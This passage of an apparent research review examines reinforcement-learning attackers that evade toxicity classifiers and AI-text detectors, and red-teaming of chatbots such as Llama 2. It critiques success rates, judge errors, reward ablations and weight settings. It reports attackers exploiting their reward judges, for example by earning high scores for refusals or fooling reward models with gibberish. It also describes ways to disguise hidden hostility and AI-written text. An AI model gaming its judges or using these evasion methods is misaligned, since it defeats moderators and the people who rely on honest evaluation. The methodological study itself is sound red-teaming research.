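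When Kang and colleagues test disguised spellings, they instead count each disguised version of a toxic reply as a separate text. Each reply has up to four versions, so their ASR of 69.48% is a rate per version. If they had counted a reply as missed whenever at least one of its versions got past the classifier, the ASR would be at least as high and probably higher.

Przybyła and colleagues report how many times, on average, an attack queries the classifier per text. XARELLO may restart up to 18 times on a short text and make up to 200 replacements in total, so its success rate alone is a poor measure of the effort involved. Against one fact-checking classifier, XARELLO succeeded on 99.5% of texts with an average of 7.4 queries, while BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 77% with an average of 147 queries.

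But these averages leave out the queries used to train XARELLO. For fact-checking, it trained on 3,200 texts in 20 passes, with up to 25 replacements per text in each pass, which allows as many as 1.6 million queries. After training, XARELLO uses about 140 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK. If training had used the full allowance, XARELLO would need to attack more than 11,000 texts before its total fell below BERT-ATTACK's. The training queries matter less to someone who attacks the same classifier for months than to someone with a few messages to send.

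### What people found when they checked the successes

The success rates that Roth and colleagues published include errors made by their automatic checks. A small human check revealed these errors. Three of the paper's co-authors compared rewrites of 41 sentences from financial news with the originals, without knowing which method had produced each rewrite. They judged whether an investor would see the same sentiment in both texts, and the majority decided.

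Multiplying the share of rewrites that kept their label by the success rate on financial news gives a rough joint success rate.

| Method | Success rate by automatic checks | Rewrites that kept the label | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker | about 80% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongest word-substitution attack | 91% | 50% | 46% |
| Paraphrasing model before training | 13% | 100% | 13% |

The word-substitution attack scored 11 points higher than the trained attacker under the automatic checks, but this lead disappeared under the human check. Training still appears worthwhile, because the untrained paraphraser's rewrites were all valid but rarely fooled the classifier.

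The product may understate the trained attacker's result. The attacker produced many successful rewrites of most sentences, and the annotators judged a selection of them. If the valid rewrites were spread evenly, most sentences would have at least one, and the attacker's true success rate could be close to 80%. If they were concentrated in a few sentences, the rate would be nearer 47%. The word-substitution attack produced only one rewrite per sentence, so its product doesn't have this problem.

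The sample is also small. With 41 rewrites, the true share for the word-substitution attack could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, so the difference between 59% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The paraphrasing model's perfect result is based on only 18 of the 41 sentences, because the model failed to fool the classifier on the other 23.

The 59% also can't be used to correct the 85.5% for film reviews, because the human check used different texts and a different decoding method. Roth and colleagues thought their attacker paraphrased financial news better than film reviews, probably because its language is simpler, so the share of valid rewrites may be lower for film reviews.

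### How judges' errors change the rates

Any rate that separates valid from invalid texts depends on a judge, whether a person or a model. If the judge mistakes harmless text for toxic text, the ASR usually rises, because the classifier will normally have accepted the harmless text. Suppose the true ASR is $a$, the valid share is $v$, and the judge recognises every toxic text but also labels a fraction $e$ of the harmless ones toxic. If the classifier accepts all harmless text, the measured ASR is

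$$\frac{v a + (1-v)\,e}{v + (1-v)\,e}$$

If the true ASR is 50% and the judge's error rate is 5%, the measured ASR is 51% when 80% of the attacker's outputs are valid, and 66% when only 10% are. The same judge is therefore much less reliable for an attacker that writes mostly harmless text.

The opposite error, where the judge fails to recognise toxic texts, lowers the ASR when the classifier misses the same texts. Suppose an attacker writes 50 toxic texts and the classifier misses 25, but the judge also misses 10 of those 25. These 10 are excluded from the calculation, leaving 15 misses among 40 texts, and the measured ASR falls from 50% to 38%. The best-disguised texts are the most likely to be excluded.

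A judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, an attacker that always fails will still appear to succeed on 38% of texts when it has 48 attempts at each.

The annotators who rated CITA's replies on four five-point scales agreed fairly well, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.78 for harmfulness to 0.83 for evasiveness. But the ASR depends on a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each reply is toxic, and Kang and colleagues don't report agreement for that decision. Two annotators who give a reply 4 and 5 for harmfulness would both call it toxic, while a smaller disagreement about a borderline reply could change whether it counts at all.

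When an attacker probes a whole system, the judge must also decide whether the response achieved the intended goal. Liu and colleagues found 274 cases in which their judge, Anthropic's language model Opus 4.8, wrongly credited an attack with breaking the intended policy. They had selected cases in which the judge's explanation suggested a mismatch, and one author then confirmed all 274 by reading the goal, success criterion and response for each. This shows that such errors occur, but not how often, because Liu and colleagues chose cases that were likely to be errors and don't say how many correct decisions were in the pool they chose from. Only one person reviewed the cases, so it is also unknown how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

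Liu and colleagues then gave the 274 cases to Jev, a commercial model designed to make decisions rather than write text. It rejected 223 of them (81%). Jev is generally stricter than Opus, and in a broader set of recorded attacks it rejected about a third of those Opus had credited. Since it rejected a much larger share of the 274, it probably detected many of the specific errors. The test can't measure how many real successes Jev would also reject.

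Agreement with an existing judge is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues trained Laya, a smaller model, on Opus's decisions, which raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%. But a model trained this way may also learn Opus's mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not test Laya on the 274 cases.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

An attacker trained on a judge's scores can learn to trigger the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues saw this when they used a hate-speech classifier as the reward for attacking Llama 2, a chatbot with extensive safety training. The attacker learned to write prompts that Llama 2 refused but that still earned high scores. In four examples they print, the classifier gave scores between 0.72 and 0.96, although Llama 2 refused every time. Llama Guard, a classifier built on a large language model to screen chatbot conversations, scored the same exchanges between 0.00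 and 0.02.

The hate-speech classifier read each prompt together with the reply, and several of the refusals repeated violent words from the prompts, which may have misled it. Two other training methods also exploited the classifier, so the fault wasn't specific to Lee and colleagues' method. They switched to Llama Guard for all the chatbots with safety training.

Llama Guard appears to be a much better judge, but it supplied both the training reward and the published success rates for these chatbots. Any prompts that fooled Llama Guard would have counted as successes too. Testing the prompts on other chatbots doesn't rule this out, because a prompt that fools the judge may do so whichever chatbot replies. A stronger test would use a second judge not used in training, or human labels for a random sample of the successes. Researchers already keep some detectors out of training for the same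 reason.

A reply can be correctly judged unsafe without being likely to help anyone cause harm. Lee and colleagues print one reply, which Llama Guard scored at 0.92, that describes in general terms how manufacturers combine powders in pills. Another, scored at 0.81, outlines a casino heist with steps such as gathering a team and creating a distraction. A chatbot developer may want to prevent both replies, but neither excerpt gives a criminal much practical help.

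A judge can also grade how specific and convincing a reply is, but a detailed, confident answer can still be wrong. To measure usefulness directly, researchers would need questions with known answers, so they could compare the chatbot's accuracy with and without the attack.

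## What happens when one part of the reward is removed

Wen and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both ran ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system and measure what changes. Both groups trained attackers on the evasion reward alone, the validity reward alone, and the two together. In both studies, the attacker trained only to evade the classifier wrote mostly harmless text. The attack success rate (ASR) can be high despite this failure because it is calculated only on toxic replies.

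### Attackers trained on a single reward

In the 2023 ablation by Wen and colleagues, the validity reward came from the preference model and the evasion reward came from the BAD classifier. The ASR is an average over five classifiers, and the last two columns were calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Toxic replies | ASR | Toxic and missed (joint success rate) | Toxic but caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
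| Warm start only | 54.02% | 76.67% | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| Warm start, then evasion reward only | 20.90% | 86.34% | 18.0% | 2.9% |
| Warm start, then validity reward only | 54.61% | 81.75% | 44.6% | 10.0% |
| Warm start, then both rewards | 58.84% | 86.58% | 50.9% | 7.9% |

Only 18 of every 100 replies from the evasion-only attacker were toxic texts that a classifier missed, down from 41 before any reinforcement learning. A developer collecting misses would have done better to stop after the warm start. The evasion-only attacker's ASR was still almost as high as that of the attacker trained on both rewards.

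The ASR rose because the number of toxic replies that the classifiers caught fell by 77%, while the number they missed fell by only 56%. The attacker may have kept some replies that were already well hidden and dropped most of the others, so the higher ASR doesn't show that the attacker became better at disguising hostility. The ASR is also based on few examples, only about 65 toxic replies if the attacker wrote one reply to each of the 311 test queries.

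In their ablation, Kang and colleagues measured ASR on three of their seven detectors: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-8B. The warm-start row below comes from their main results for the same detectors, and the joint success rates are again calculated from the other figures. Annotators rated implicitness and evasiveness from 1 to 5.

| Training | Toxic replies | ASR | Joint success rate | Implicitness | Evasiveness |
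|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 53.3% | 47.9% | 25.5% | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| Warm start, then evasion reward only | 9.60% | Not reported | At most 9.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Warm start, then validity reward only | 52.75% | 53.11% | 28.0% | 3.92 | 3.34 |
| Warm start, then both rewards | 77.51% | 59.07% | 45.8% | 4.00 | 3.77 |

The joint success rate for both rewards is lower here than the 53% for all seven detectors, mainly because the ablation leaves out two commercial services that missed about 90% of the toxic replies.

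Kang and colleagues give no ASR for the evasion-only attacker because they consider its outputs too rarely toxic (9.60%) to form a valid test set. Even if the detectors had missed every toxic reply, its joint success rate would be well under half that of the warm-started attacker. An ASR would still have been useful for comparison with the earlier study. If the attacker answered all 1,361 test contexts, about 131 replies were toxic, enough to estimate the ASR to within roughly nine percentage points. The annotators may have checked a smaller sample, though, since no whole number of replies out of 1,361 gives 9.60%.

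On its own, the validity reward produced about half of the total rise in ASR in both studies (5.1 of 9.9 points in English and 5.2 of 11.2 in Chinese). This makes sense because both validity rewards favour hidden hostility over open abuse, so they partly reward evasion too. But neither increased the share of toxic replies, which stayed within a point of its level after the warm start, so they seem to have changed how the attackers expressed hostility more than how often they did so.

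The human ratings for CITA fit this reading. Training on the validity reward alone accounts for most of the rise in implicitness but less than half of the rise in evasiveness, which is how likely annotators thought a toxic reply was to get past a moderator. Adding the evasion reward made the replies only slightly more indirect, but annotators rated them noticeably more evasive.

### Why evasion-only training leads to harmless text

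Harmless text can receive the same low toxicity score as well-hidden hostility and is much easier to write. Wen and colleagues therefore expected the collapse and added the preference model to prevent it.

The collapse was larger than this explanation alone would predict. Out of every 100 replies the English attacker wrote after the warm start, about 35 were toxic and missed by the BAD classifier, 19 were toxic and caught, and 46 were harmless. If reinforcement learning had removed only the 19 that the classifier caught, 43% of the remaining replies would have been toxic, but the actual figure was 21%. For CITA, the same calculation gives about 41%, assuming the training detector missed 60% of the toxic replies, compared with an actual figure of 9.6%.

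A likely reason is that an attacker learns general ways of writing and can't choose each reply separately, because it doesn't know in advance which sarcastic remarks will pass. With CITA's evasion reward of 1 or −1, a hostile style that passes 60% of the time earns 0.2 on average, while a friendly style that always passes earns 1. Training therefore favours the friendly style, even in contexts where a hostile reply would have passed.

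Wen and colleagues' penalty adds further pressure, because it still favours lower toxicity scores after a reply has passed. If the ablation kept the usual weights of 5 for the classifier and 0.1 for the KL penalty, the best possible attacker would write a reply $y$ to a query $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{-50\,P(\text{toxic} \mid x, y)}$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the warm-started attacker. Take a harmless reply with a toxicity probability of 0.02 and a sarcastic one with a probability of 0.07. Both pass easily, but the difference of 0.05 makes the harmless reply $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as likely relative to the sarcastic one as it was after the warm start.

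CITA's reward has no such gradation, yet its evasion-only attacker wrote even less toxic text, so the collapse can happen without a graded penalty. The two figures don't show that a label-only reward is worse, because the studies also differ in language, model, training algorithm and detector.

It is unclear how much of CITA's invalid text was harmless and how much was nonsense. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attacker wrote abnormal, irrelevant or weak replies, but they give no examples or counts of each type. Nonsense would have worked if the training detector labelled it safe. Kang and colleagues later trained another detector as a defence and instructed it to label unclear text as safe, and the training detector may have had similar instructions. Roth and colleagues saw fragments and padded sentences while training their attacker, as described earlier.

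Training on an evasion reward alone is almost the same as training a chatbot to be less toxic. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trained a small model on a toxicity classifier's score to reduce its toxicity. The model settled on fairly neutral descriptions, many of them repetitive. The paper attributes the repetition to a quirk of the classifier and the lack of any term to preserve fluency. Repetitive neutral text still meets the goal of making a chatbot less toxic, but it fails as an attack.

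A related experiment suggests that the severity of the collapse depends on the model. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trained chatbots using feedback from a guard model that screens their answers, normally combined with a second reward model. When the guard's feedback was the only reward, the smallest chatbot learned to refuse almost everything, since the guard accepts a refusal whatever the question. But for the mid-sized chatbots, the guard-only reward worked best. The paper suggests that the smallest model lacked the capacity to do better. Neither toxicity study repeated its evasion-only test with attackers of other sizes, so a larger attacker might keep more of its toxicity, though the reward would still not encourage it.

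### Why adding the evasion reward may have made more outputs valid

Adding the evasion reward to the validity reward raised the attacker's share of toxic replies from 54.6% to 58.8% in the English study and from 52.8% to 77.5% in the Chinese one. This is unexpected because the evasion reward on its own drives toxicity down.

In CITA, the evasion reward helped mainly by making the attacker write toxic text more often, which the reward doesn't directly encourage. When Kang and colleagues used both rewards, the joint success rate rose from 28.0% to 45.8%. It would have reached only 31.2% if the attack success rate had risen but the toxic share had stayed the same. Developers who build a similar attacker can't count on the gain from more frequent toxic text until someone has explained or repeated it.

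The four-point English difference could be due to chance, since two equally toxic attackers would often differ by that much on 311 test queries. The Chinese difference of 25 points, on 1,361 contexts, is far too large to come from the choice of test contexts. It could come partly from training, because two runs with the same reward can produce different attackers. Neither study reports repeated runs for its ablation, so the normal variation in the toxic share is unknown. Roth and colleagues repeated their training and found wide variation between runs.

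Another possibility is that the evasion reward made training more effective overall. In Wen and colleagues' results, the attacker trained only on the preference model's score ended with an average score of 1.89, while the one trained on both rewards reached 2.47. An attacker trained only to raise that score would normally be expected to raise it more than one also trained to evade detection. Either the preference-only attacker had not finished improving, or the KL penalty limited its improvement.

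The KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, so it would outweigh the missing 0.58 points only if reaching the higher score meant moving at least 5.8 further from the warm-started attacker in KL divergence. That is possible, but Wen and colleagues don't report the divergence. The classifier's penalty can change the reward by up to five points, so it could have led the attacker to make a change that the preference score alone did not justify. Both rewards discourage open abuse, so the classifier's penalty could also have raised the preference score.

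In CITA, GRPO could produce the same effect in a different way. When all eight replies in a group receive the same quality grade, their evasion rewards can still differ, so more groups contribute to training. However, this would explain a larger change in the attacker's writing better than a change towards toxicity. Kang and colleagues don't publish the average quality grades, which would show whether the attacker trained on both rewards also did better on the quality reward.

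The detector doesn't see the context of a reply, which may also matter. CITA's combined reward is highest for replies that look innocent alone but are hostile in context, so training on both rewards may lead the attacker to connect its hostility more closely to the discussion. The annotators read the context, so they may have recognised these replies as toxic more often than vague sarcasm. Asking them to judge the replies with and without the context would test this.

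Two rewards may also be harder to exploit than one. A single learned reward can fail badly, and Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* with reward models that score chatbot answers. They trained a language model to maximise one such model's score and converted its outputs into meaningless strings. The strings averaged 33.64 and 43.78 in two versions of the attack, compared with 17.48 for reference answers written by GPT-5. Because the conversion deliberately took the search outside ordinary language, the result shows how wrong a reward model can be, but not how often normal training would find such errors.

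Exploitation is a weak explanation for the higher toxic share, though. A quality judge's most damaging error is to give a harmless reply a high grade. The evasion reward doesn't correct this error, because the detector rightly accepts the same reply. The evasion reward could only discourage texts that the judge overrates and the detector catches, such as some open insults. In CITA, GPT-4o-mini also supplied both rewards, so the rewards may share some mistakes.

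### Realism and variety in attacks on chatbots

Researchers have found other cases in which an extra requirement made an attack on a chatbot more successful. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, searched for short prompts that would make a chatbot respond unsafely. They counted an attack as successful when their classifier flagged the response.

Their method represents a prompt as six positions, with a probability at each position for every token in the vocabulary. The chatbot responds, and the classifier estimates the probability that the response is safe. The method uses a mathematical approximation to calculate how a small change to any of the prompt's probabilities would affect this estimate, and adjusts the prompt accordingly. The plain version doesn't require the prompt to make sense. A second version adds a realism loss, which penalizes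 tokens to which a language model assigns low probability given the preceding ones.

Wichers and colleagues ran each of these versions 200 times, with one prompt per run. They also trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, following Perez and colleagues, and took 200 prompts from it. A larger classifier, not used in the search, checked the responses. The success rates in the table count only unique prompts.

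| Method | Success, classifier reads response only | Success, classifier reads prompt and response | Coherence of prompts (1–5) | Overlap between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient search | 12% | 33% | 1.73 | 0.24 |
| With realism loss | 62% | 86% | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| Search with the prompt hidden from the classifier | 57% | 42% | 1.35 | 0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12% | 11% | 5.00 | 0.35 |

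The realism loss accounts for only part of the rise from 12% to 62%. For the 62% result, Wichers and colleagues also removed German words from the vocabulary, because the search had been drifting towards German, where the classifier was less reliable. With those words left in, the realism loss raised the success rate to 44%, still more than three times the plain method's rate. The 200 separate runs make this comparison much better supported than one between two single runs.

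They attribute the improvement to variety, since the prompts overlapped much less and the success rate doesn't count duplicates. Fewer false alarms may also have contributed. The smaller classifier used in the search flagged 71% of the plain method's results, but the larger one flagged only 33% given the same information. With the realism loss, the two rates were 94% and 86%. Unnatural prompts may have caused the smaller classifier to make errors that the larger one didn't.

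Coherence alone did not make a method successful. Two co-authors gave every prompt from the reinforcement-learning attacker the top rating for coherence, but the prompts were repetitive, and doubling the sample to 400 increased the number of unique successes only from 22 to 24. Hiding the prompt from the classifier gave a 57% success rate, but with the least coherent prompts. It stopped the search from succeeding by writing an offensive prompt that led the classifier to rate the response as offensive because of the prompt. A realism requirement helps when the search exploits the classifier through unnatural text, but a developer can sometimes block the exploit directly.

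In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) removed the reward for variety to test its effect. Their attacker wrote prompts to draw toxic text from GPT-2-xl, an older language model. One part of the reward came from classifiers that judged GPT-2-xl's responses. The other part rose when the prompts in a batch differed from each other, which the researchers measured by comparing GPT-2-xl's internal representations of the prompts.

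With both parts of the reward, 31% of the responses were toxic on average over two training runs, compared with less than 1% for text the model produced unprompted. Without the diversity reward, the attacker did little but repeat two ordinary words, and none of the responses were toxic. In a second experiment, Casper and colleagues trained an attacker to make a version of GPT-3 produce false statements. When they removed the diversity reward, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

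The complete failure in the toxicity experiment is surprising because the attacker was still rewarded for toxic responses. Perez and colleagues' attacker also became repetitive, but it repeated a question that worked. Casper and colleagues' attacker may have become stuck on its two words before it found anything better, or it may have fooled the classifiers that supplied its reward. Casper and colleagues trained those classifiers to imitate another toxicity classifier, which they used to count the toxic responses. They don't report how the reward classifiers scored the repetitive prompts, so either explanation is possible.

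Rewarding diversity doesn't make the outputs valid. In the experiment on false statements, Casper and colleagues kept the diversity reward and compared classifiers trained on different data. The classifiers trained on an existing collection of true and false claims labelled 95% of the resulting responses false, but the responses were mostly toxic descriptions of violence that made no claim that could be true or false. These classifiers had only two labels, and neither fit such text.

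Casper and colleagues then had people label 20,000 of the target model's own statements as true, false or neither. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to train an attacker, which drew responses about American politics from the target model. Many of these resembled misinformation. The classifiers labelled 74% of the responses false, but the same classifiers had supplied the reward, and several of the printed responses are too garbled to count as clear claims. The third label seems to have kept the attacker closer to its task, but it didn't fully solve the problem. When ChatGPT supplied the three labels instead of people, the attacker produced toxic text and strings resembling computer code.

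### Disguising AI-written text

*StyleShield* (Zheng, 2026) reports that removing the evasion reward made little difference to evasion. A valid output must preserve the original's content and read naturally, but it doesn't have to be harmful, because the targets are detectors that estimate whether an AI system wrote a text.

StyleShield learns from 436,000 pairs of Chinese texts, each a human-written passage and an AI-written version of it. It learns to reconstruct the human passage from a noisy mixture of the two. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B, supplies information about the content of the AI version. Zheng also adds a small penalty based on one detector's confidence that the output is AI-written. The table shows the results against that detector at the strongest rewriting setting. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and averages 16.5 for the human texts.

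| Version | Outputs that evade the detector | Similarity of meaning | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 94.6% | 0.928 | 21.2 |
| Without the detector penalty | 92.4% | 0.921 | 26.1 |
| Without the content information from Qwen | 99.9% | 0.731 | 132.7 |

Zheng removed the content information, which was an input to the model rather than a term in its reward. The effect was much the same as removing the validity reward from a toxicity attacker. Evasion became almost perfect because the model no longer had to preserve the text's meaning. In both cases, the model lost what kept its output relevant to the task.

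Removing the detector penalty barely affected evasion at this setting, and at a slightly milder one, removing it raised evasion from 79.7% to 89.4%. One reason may be that Zheng had already used the detector to select the training data, keeping only pairs in which it gave the human text a probability below 0.1 of being AI-written and the AI text a probability above 0.9. A model trained to turn the AI text into the human text learns to evade this detector even without a penalty. The ablation therefore measures what the penalty adds when the detector has already selected the data, and doesn't show that an attacker could manage without a detector.

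The penalty appeared to improve quality, since perplexity was higher and similarity slightly lower without it. Zheng suggests that the penalty teaches the model to evade detection through targeted changes in style, which reduces the need to distort the content. This resembles the CITA result, in which an evasion reward also seemed to make the outputs more valid, but the evidence is no stronger. Zheng reports only one model per version and planned to train the ablated versions for 60,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the full model. Training length may not explain the difference in quality, however, because the full model's published results come from a copy saved after 30,000 steps.

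Perplexity is also an ambiguous measure of quality here. Zheng treats the full model's score of about 21 as a sign of human-like variety, even though that is above the human average, but treats a score of 26 as a loss of fluency. Four native speakers rated 100 of the full model's rewrites for fluency and content, but Zheng reports no such ratings for the version without the penalty, so we don't know whether readers would find its text worse.

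## How results change with the reward weights and the amount of rewriting

Removing a reward is the same as setting its weight to zero. A developer who keeps both rewards must still choose their weights, and one who rewrites texts must also decide how much change to allow. Several published comparisons come from small tests or single training runs, so they are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

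### The weight on the classifier

In 2023, Wen and colleagues trained their attacker with several weights on the BAD classifier's score. Up to a point, a larger weight raised the attack success rate (ASR) over toxic replies while the share of replies that were toxic stayed about the same. Beyond that point, the toxic share fell substantially. They chose a weight of 5 and published the results as curves, without a table of values.

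A simplified calculation shows why the toxic share could hold steady and then drop quickly. Suppose the preference model scores every toxic reply higher than every harmless one by $\Delta R$, and the classifier's toxicity probability is higher for the toxic replies by $\Delta P$. If $s_0$ is the toxic share after the warm start, $\alpha$ the weight on the classifier and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty, the best possible attacker has a toxic share $s$ given by

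$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\; e^{(\Delta R - \alpha\,\Delta P)/\beta}$$

Toxic replies get a higher total reward as long as the classifier weight $\alpha$ is below $\Delta R/\Delta P$. If $\Delta R$ is 1.5 and $\Delta P$ is 0.2, the tipping point is $\alpha = 7.5$. With a KL weight of 0.1 and a warm start that is 54% toxic, the toxic share at the optimum is 96% when $\alpha$ is 6, 76% at 7, 30% at 8 and 6% at 9. In practice the fall would be more gradual, because training stops short of the optimum and each query has its own tipping point.

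The tipping point also depends on the classifier. If developers improve the classifier so that $\Delta P$ doubles to 0.4, the tipping point in this example drops to 3.75. A weight of 5, which worked against the old classifier, would then push the attacker towards harmless text. Developers who retrain a classifier should therefore check the weight again.

The toxic share may also have begun to fall earlier than the curve shows. If Wen and colleagues tested each setting on their usual 311 queries, chance alone could hide a drop of up to about eight percentage points.

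### The weight on the KL penalty

Wen and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty. As the weight increased, the average reward and the share of toxic outputs fell, while the attack success rate (ASR) against the BAD classifier rose and then fell. They chose a weight of 0.1 and attributed the poorer results at very small weights to over-optimisation.

The fall at large weights happens because a heavy penalty keeps the attacker close to the warm-started model, which fooled the BAD classifier much less often.

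The rise at small weights is more surprising. The BAD classifier's score is part of the reward, so a less constrained attacker should evade it more often. The rise may occur because the preference model's score has no upper limit, while the classifier can lower the reward by at most 5 points. When the penalty weight is very small, the attacker may gain more by exploiting the preference model's errors than it loses when the classifier flags its output.

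The toxic share was higher at these small weights, so over-optimisation seems to have reduced evasion rather than validity. The weight with the highest ASR may therefore not have been the best one for collecting misses. At 0.1, about 53% of all replies were toxic and missed by the BAD classifier. An attacker with an ASR of 82% instead of 90% would match that share if 65% of its replies were toxic.

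Developers can't tune the two weights separately. In the formula above, doubling the KL weight halves the influence of both rewards. The tipping point stays at 7.5, but the toxic share falls more gradually. Between classifier weights of 7 and 8, it drops from 66% to 42% instead of from 76% to 30%.

### Reading a trade-off curve

Tests like these produce one attacker per setting. Researchers can plot each attacker as a point, with the valid share on the horizontal axis and the ASR on the vertical axis. If one point is further right and higher up than another, its setting is better on both measures, and developers can discard the other setting whatever their priorities. The remaining settings form the Pareto frontier, where switching to a setting with a higher ASR always lowers the valid share.

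Wen and colleagues' attacker did best on both measures when they trained it on both rewards, so adding a reward doesn't always require a trade-off.

A developer who wants to collect misses can choose between points on the frontier by comparing their joint success rates. An attacker with a valid share of 60% and an ASR of 80% produces 48 misses per 100 texts. Raising the ASR to 90% isn't worthwhile if the valid share falls to 50%, because the attacker then produces only 45 misses.

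The higher the ASR already is, the less a larger evasion weight can raise it. For Wen and colleagues' final attacker, even raising the ASR to 100% would produce fewer misses if the toxic share fell from 59% to below 51% as a result.

A frontier built from single training runs will also look better than it should, because choosing the best points favours runs that did well by luck. Repeating the training at the chosen settings would show how much of the advantage remains.

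### How far a rewrite drifts from its source

For an attacker that rewrites existing texts, a larger evasion weight can cause the output to drift away from the source. An early test of this appears in Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*. They trained a model to misspell and paraphrase film reviews and news items so that classifiers would mislabel them. Its reward was

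$$r = \gamma_A R_A + \gamma_S R_S + \gamma_L R_L$$

$R_A$ is one minus the classifier's probability for the correct label, $R_S$ measures similarity of meaning, and $R_L$ measures similarity of spelling. The main experiments used weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy then set one weight close to 1 and the other two close to 0, and read the generated text. When only the evasion weight was high, the text slowly drifted from its source but kept some connection to it. They attribute this to the model's earlier training on paraphrases and misspellings, which had taught it to stay close to the original. Their evidence is a subjective reading of examples, and the examples they printed did not necessarily fool the classifier.

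People checked 100 successful attacks made with the main weights. Their labels matched the original in 94.6% of judgements, but their average similarity rating was only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the rewrites kept the correct label more reliably than the content. The check was not repeated at other weights, so it is unclear how much the two similarity rewards contributed.

### Testing a small weight on meaning

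More recent measurements come from work on detectors of AI-written text. As with StyleShield, a rewrite is valid if it keeps the source's meaning and reads well. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphrasing model with a weighted sum of two rewards. The first rises as two detectors become less confident that the text is AI-written, and the second is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the source and the rewrite. They tested four combinations of weights on a small development set.

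| Evasion weight | Similarity weight | Detectors' average probability that the text is AI-written | Similarity to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.331 | 0.978 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.226 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.327 | 0.968 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.359 | 0.964 |

The chosen similarity weight, 0.1, gave the best evasion. It also gave higher similarity than a weight of 0.3, though by only 0.002. A weight of zero gave slightly higher similarity than 0.1 but less evasion.

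The weights may not have caused these differences. Similarity fell as its weight rose and was lowest in the run that rewarded only similarity, the opposite of what the reward should do. The similarity reward was also very weak. Ranganath and Ramesh rescale the evasion reward to a standard deviation of about 1, while two paraphrases of the same text may differ in similarity by only a few hundredths. A difference of 0.05 would change the total reward by 0.005 at a weight of 0.1, and by 0.015 at a weight of 0.3. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily have a larger effect.

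A second comparison used 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written texts. The attacker with a similarity weight of 0.1 evaded three detectors 95.0% of the time on average, and a language model rated the quality of its text at 4.10 out of 5. The attacker without a similarity reward evaded them 91.1% of the time, with a quality rating of 1.63. A repeat run with the chosen setting evaded detection 93.7% of the time, with almost the same similarity as the first run.

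This result favours the small weight on both counts, but the attacker without a similarity reward may not be typical. Its rewrites had a similarity to the source of 0.978 in the first test and 0.909 in the second, where Ranganath and Ramesh describe it as a low-fidelity checkpoint (a saved copy of the model whose rewrites stay less close to the source). Something other than the weight probably changed between the tests, perhaps the length of training.

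In the final test, on 14,656 AI-written texts and the same three detectors, evasion rose to 99.8%, but similarity fell to 0.901 and quality to 2.51. Harder texts don't seem to explain these drops, because the final attacker's similarity was also about 0.90 in another small test. This attacker may have been a later checkpoint than the one in the second comparison. If so, the last five percentage points of evasion came with a drop of about 1.6 points in quality.

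### The frontier depends on the measure

Ranganath and Ramesh compared their final attacker with several other methods on four detectors. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of human texts. These thresholds are so strict that even unmodified AI-written texts evaded detection 55% of the time. The ASR in the table counts every rewrite, including any that lost the source's meaning. Entailment is the lower of two probabilities estimated by a model, that the source implies the rewrite and that the rewrite implies the source.

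| Method | ASR | Embedding similarity | Entailment | Judged quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 71.6% | 0.974 | 0.967 | 3.78 |
| Best of four paraphrases, chosen using a detector | 78.3% | 0.973 | 0.965 | 3.77 |
| AuthorMist, an attacker trained against one detector | 79.7% | 0.958 | 0.829 | 3.15 |
| Replacing letters with look-alike characters | 96.6% | 0.923 | 0.847 | 1.97 |
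| StealthRL | 97.6% | 0.901 | 0.316 | 2.51 |

If we measure validity by embedding similarity, all five methods are on the frontier, because each rise in ASR comes with lower similarity. If we use judged quality instead, look-alike characters are not on the frontier, because StealthRL has both a higher ASR and better quality. If we use entailment, AuthorMist is not on the frontier, because look-alike characters have both a higher ASR and better entailment.

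The results also depend on the detection threshold. When the detectors may flag 5% of human texts, look-alike characters have an ASR of 93.3%, compared with 92.4% for StealthRL, and return to the frontier for judged quality.

How much evasion appears to change a text's meaning also depends on the measure. StealthRL's embedding similarity is about 7% lower than a plain paraphrase's, while its entailment score is about two-thirds lower. The attacker was trained to preserve embedding similarity, so it was barely penalized for dropping details that have little effect on embeddings.

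### More rewriting and readability

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *GradEscape*, also varied the weights of an attacker that rewrites AI-written text. It learns by minimising

$$L = \alpha L_{words} + \beta L_{meaning} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,L_{evasion}$$

The first two terms penalise changes to the wording and meaning, and the third penalises detection. The weights add up to 1, so giving less weight to preserving the source means giving more to evasion. Meng and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and produced attackers that rewrote the text to different degrees.

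They plotted the evasion rate against four measures. It rose roughly linearly as the rewrites became less similar to the source in wording and meaning. They found no such clear relationship with the two measures of readability, perplexity and an automatic score called GRUEN. They conclude that more rewriting helps evasion without necessarily making the text harder to read.

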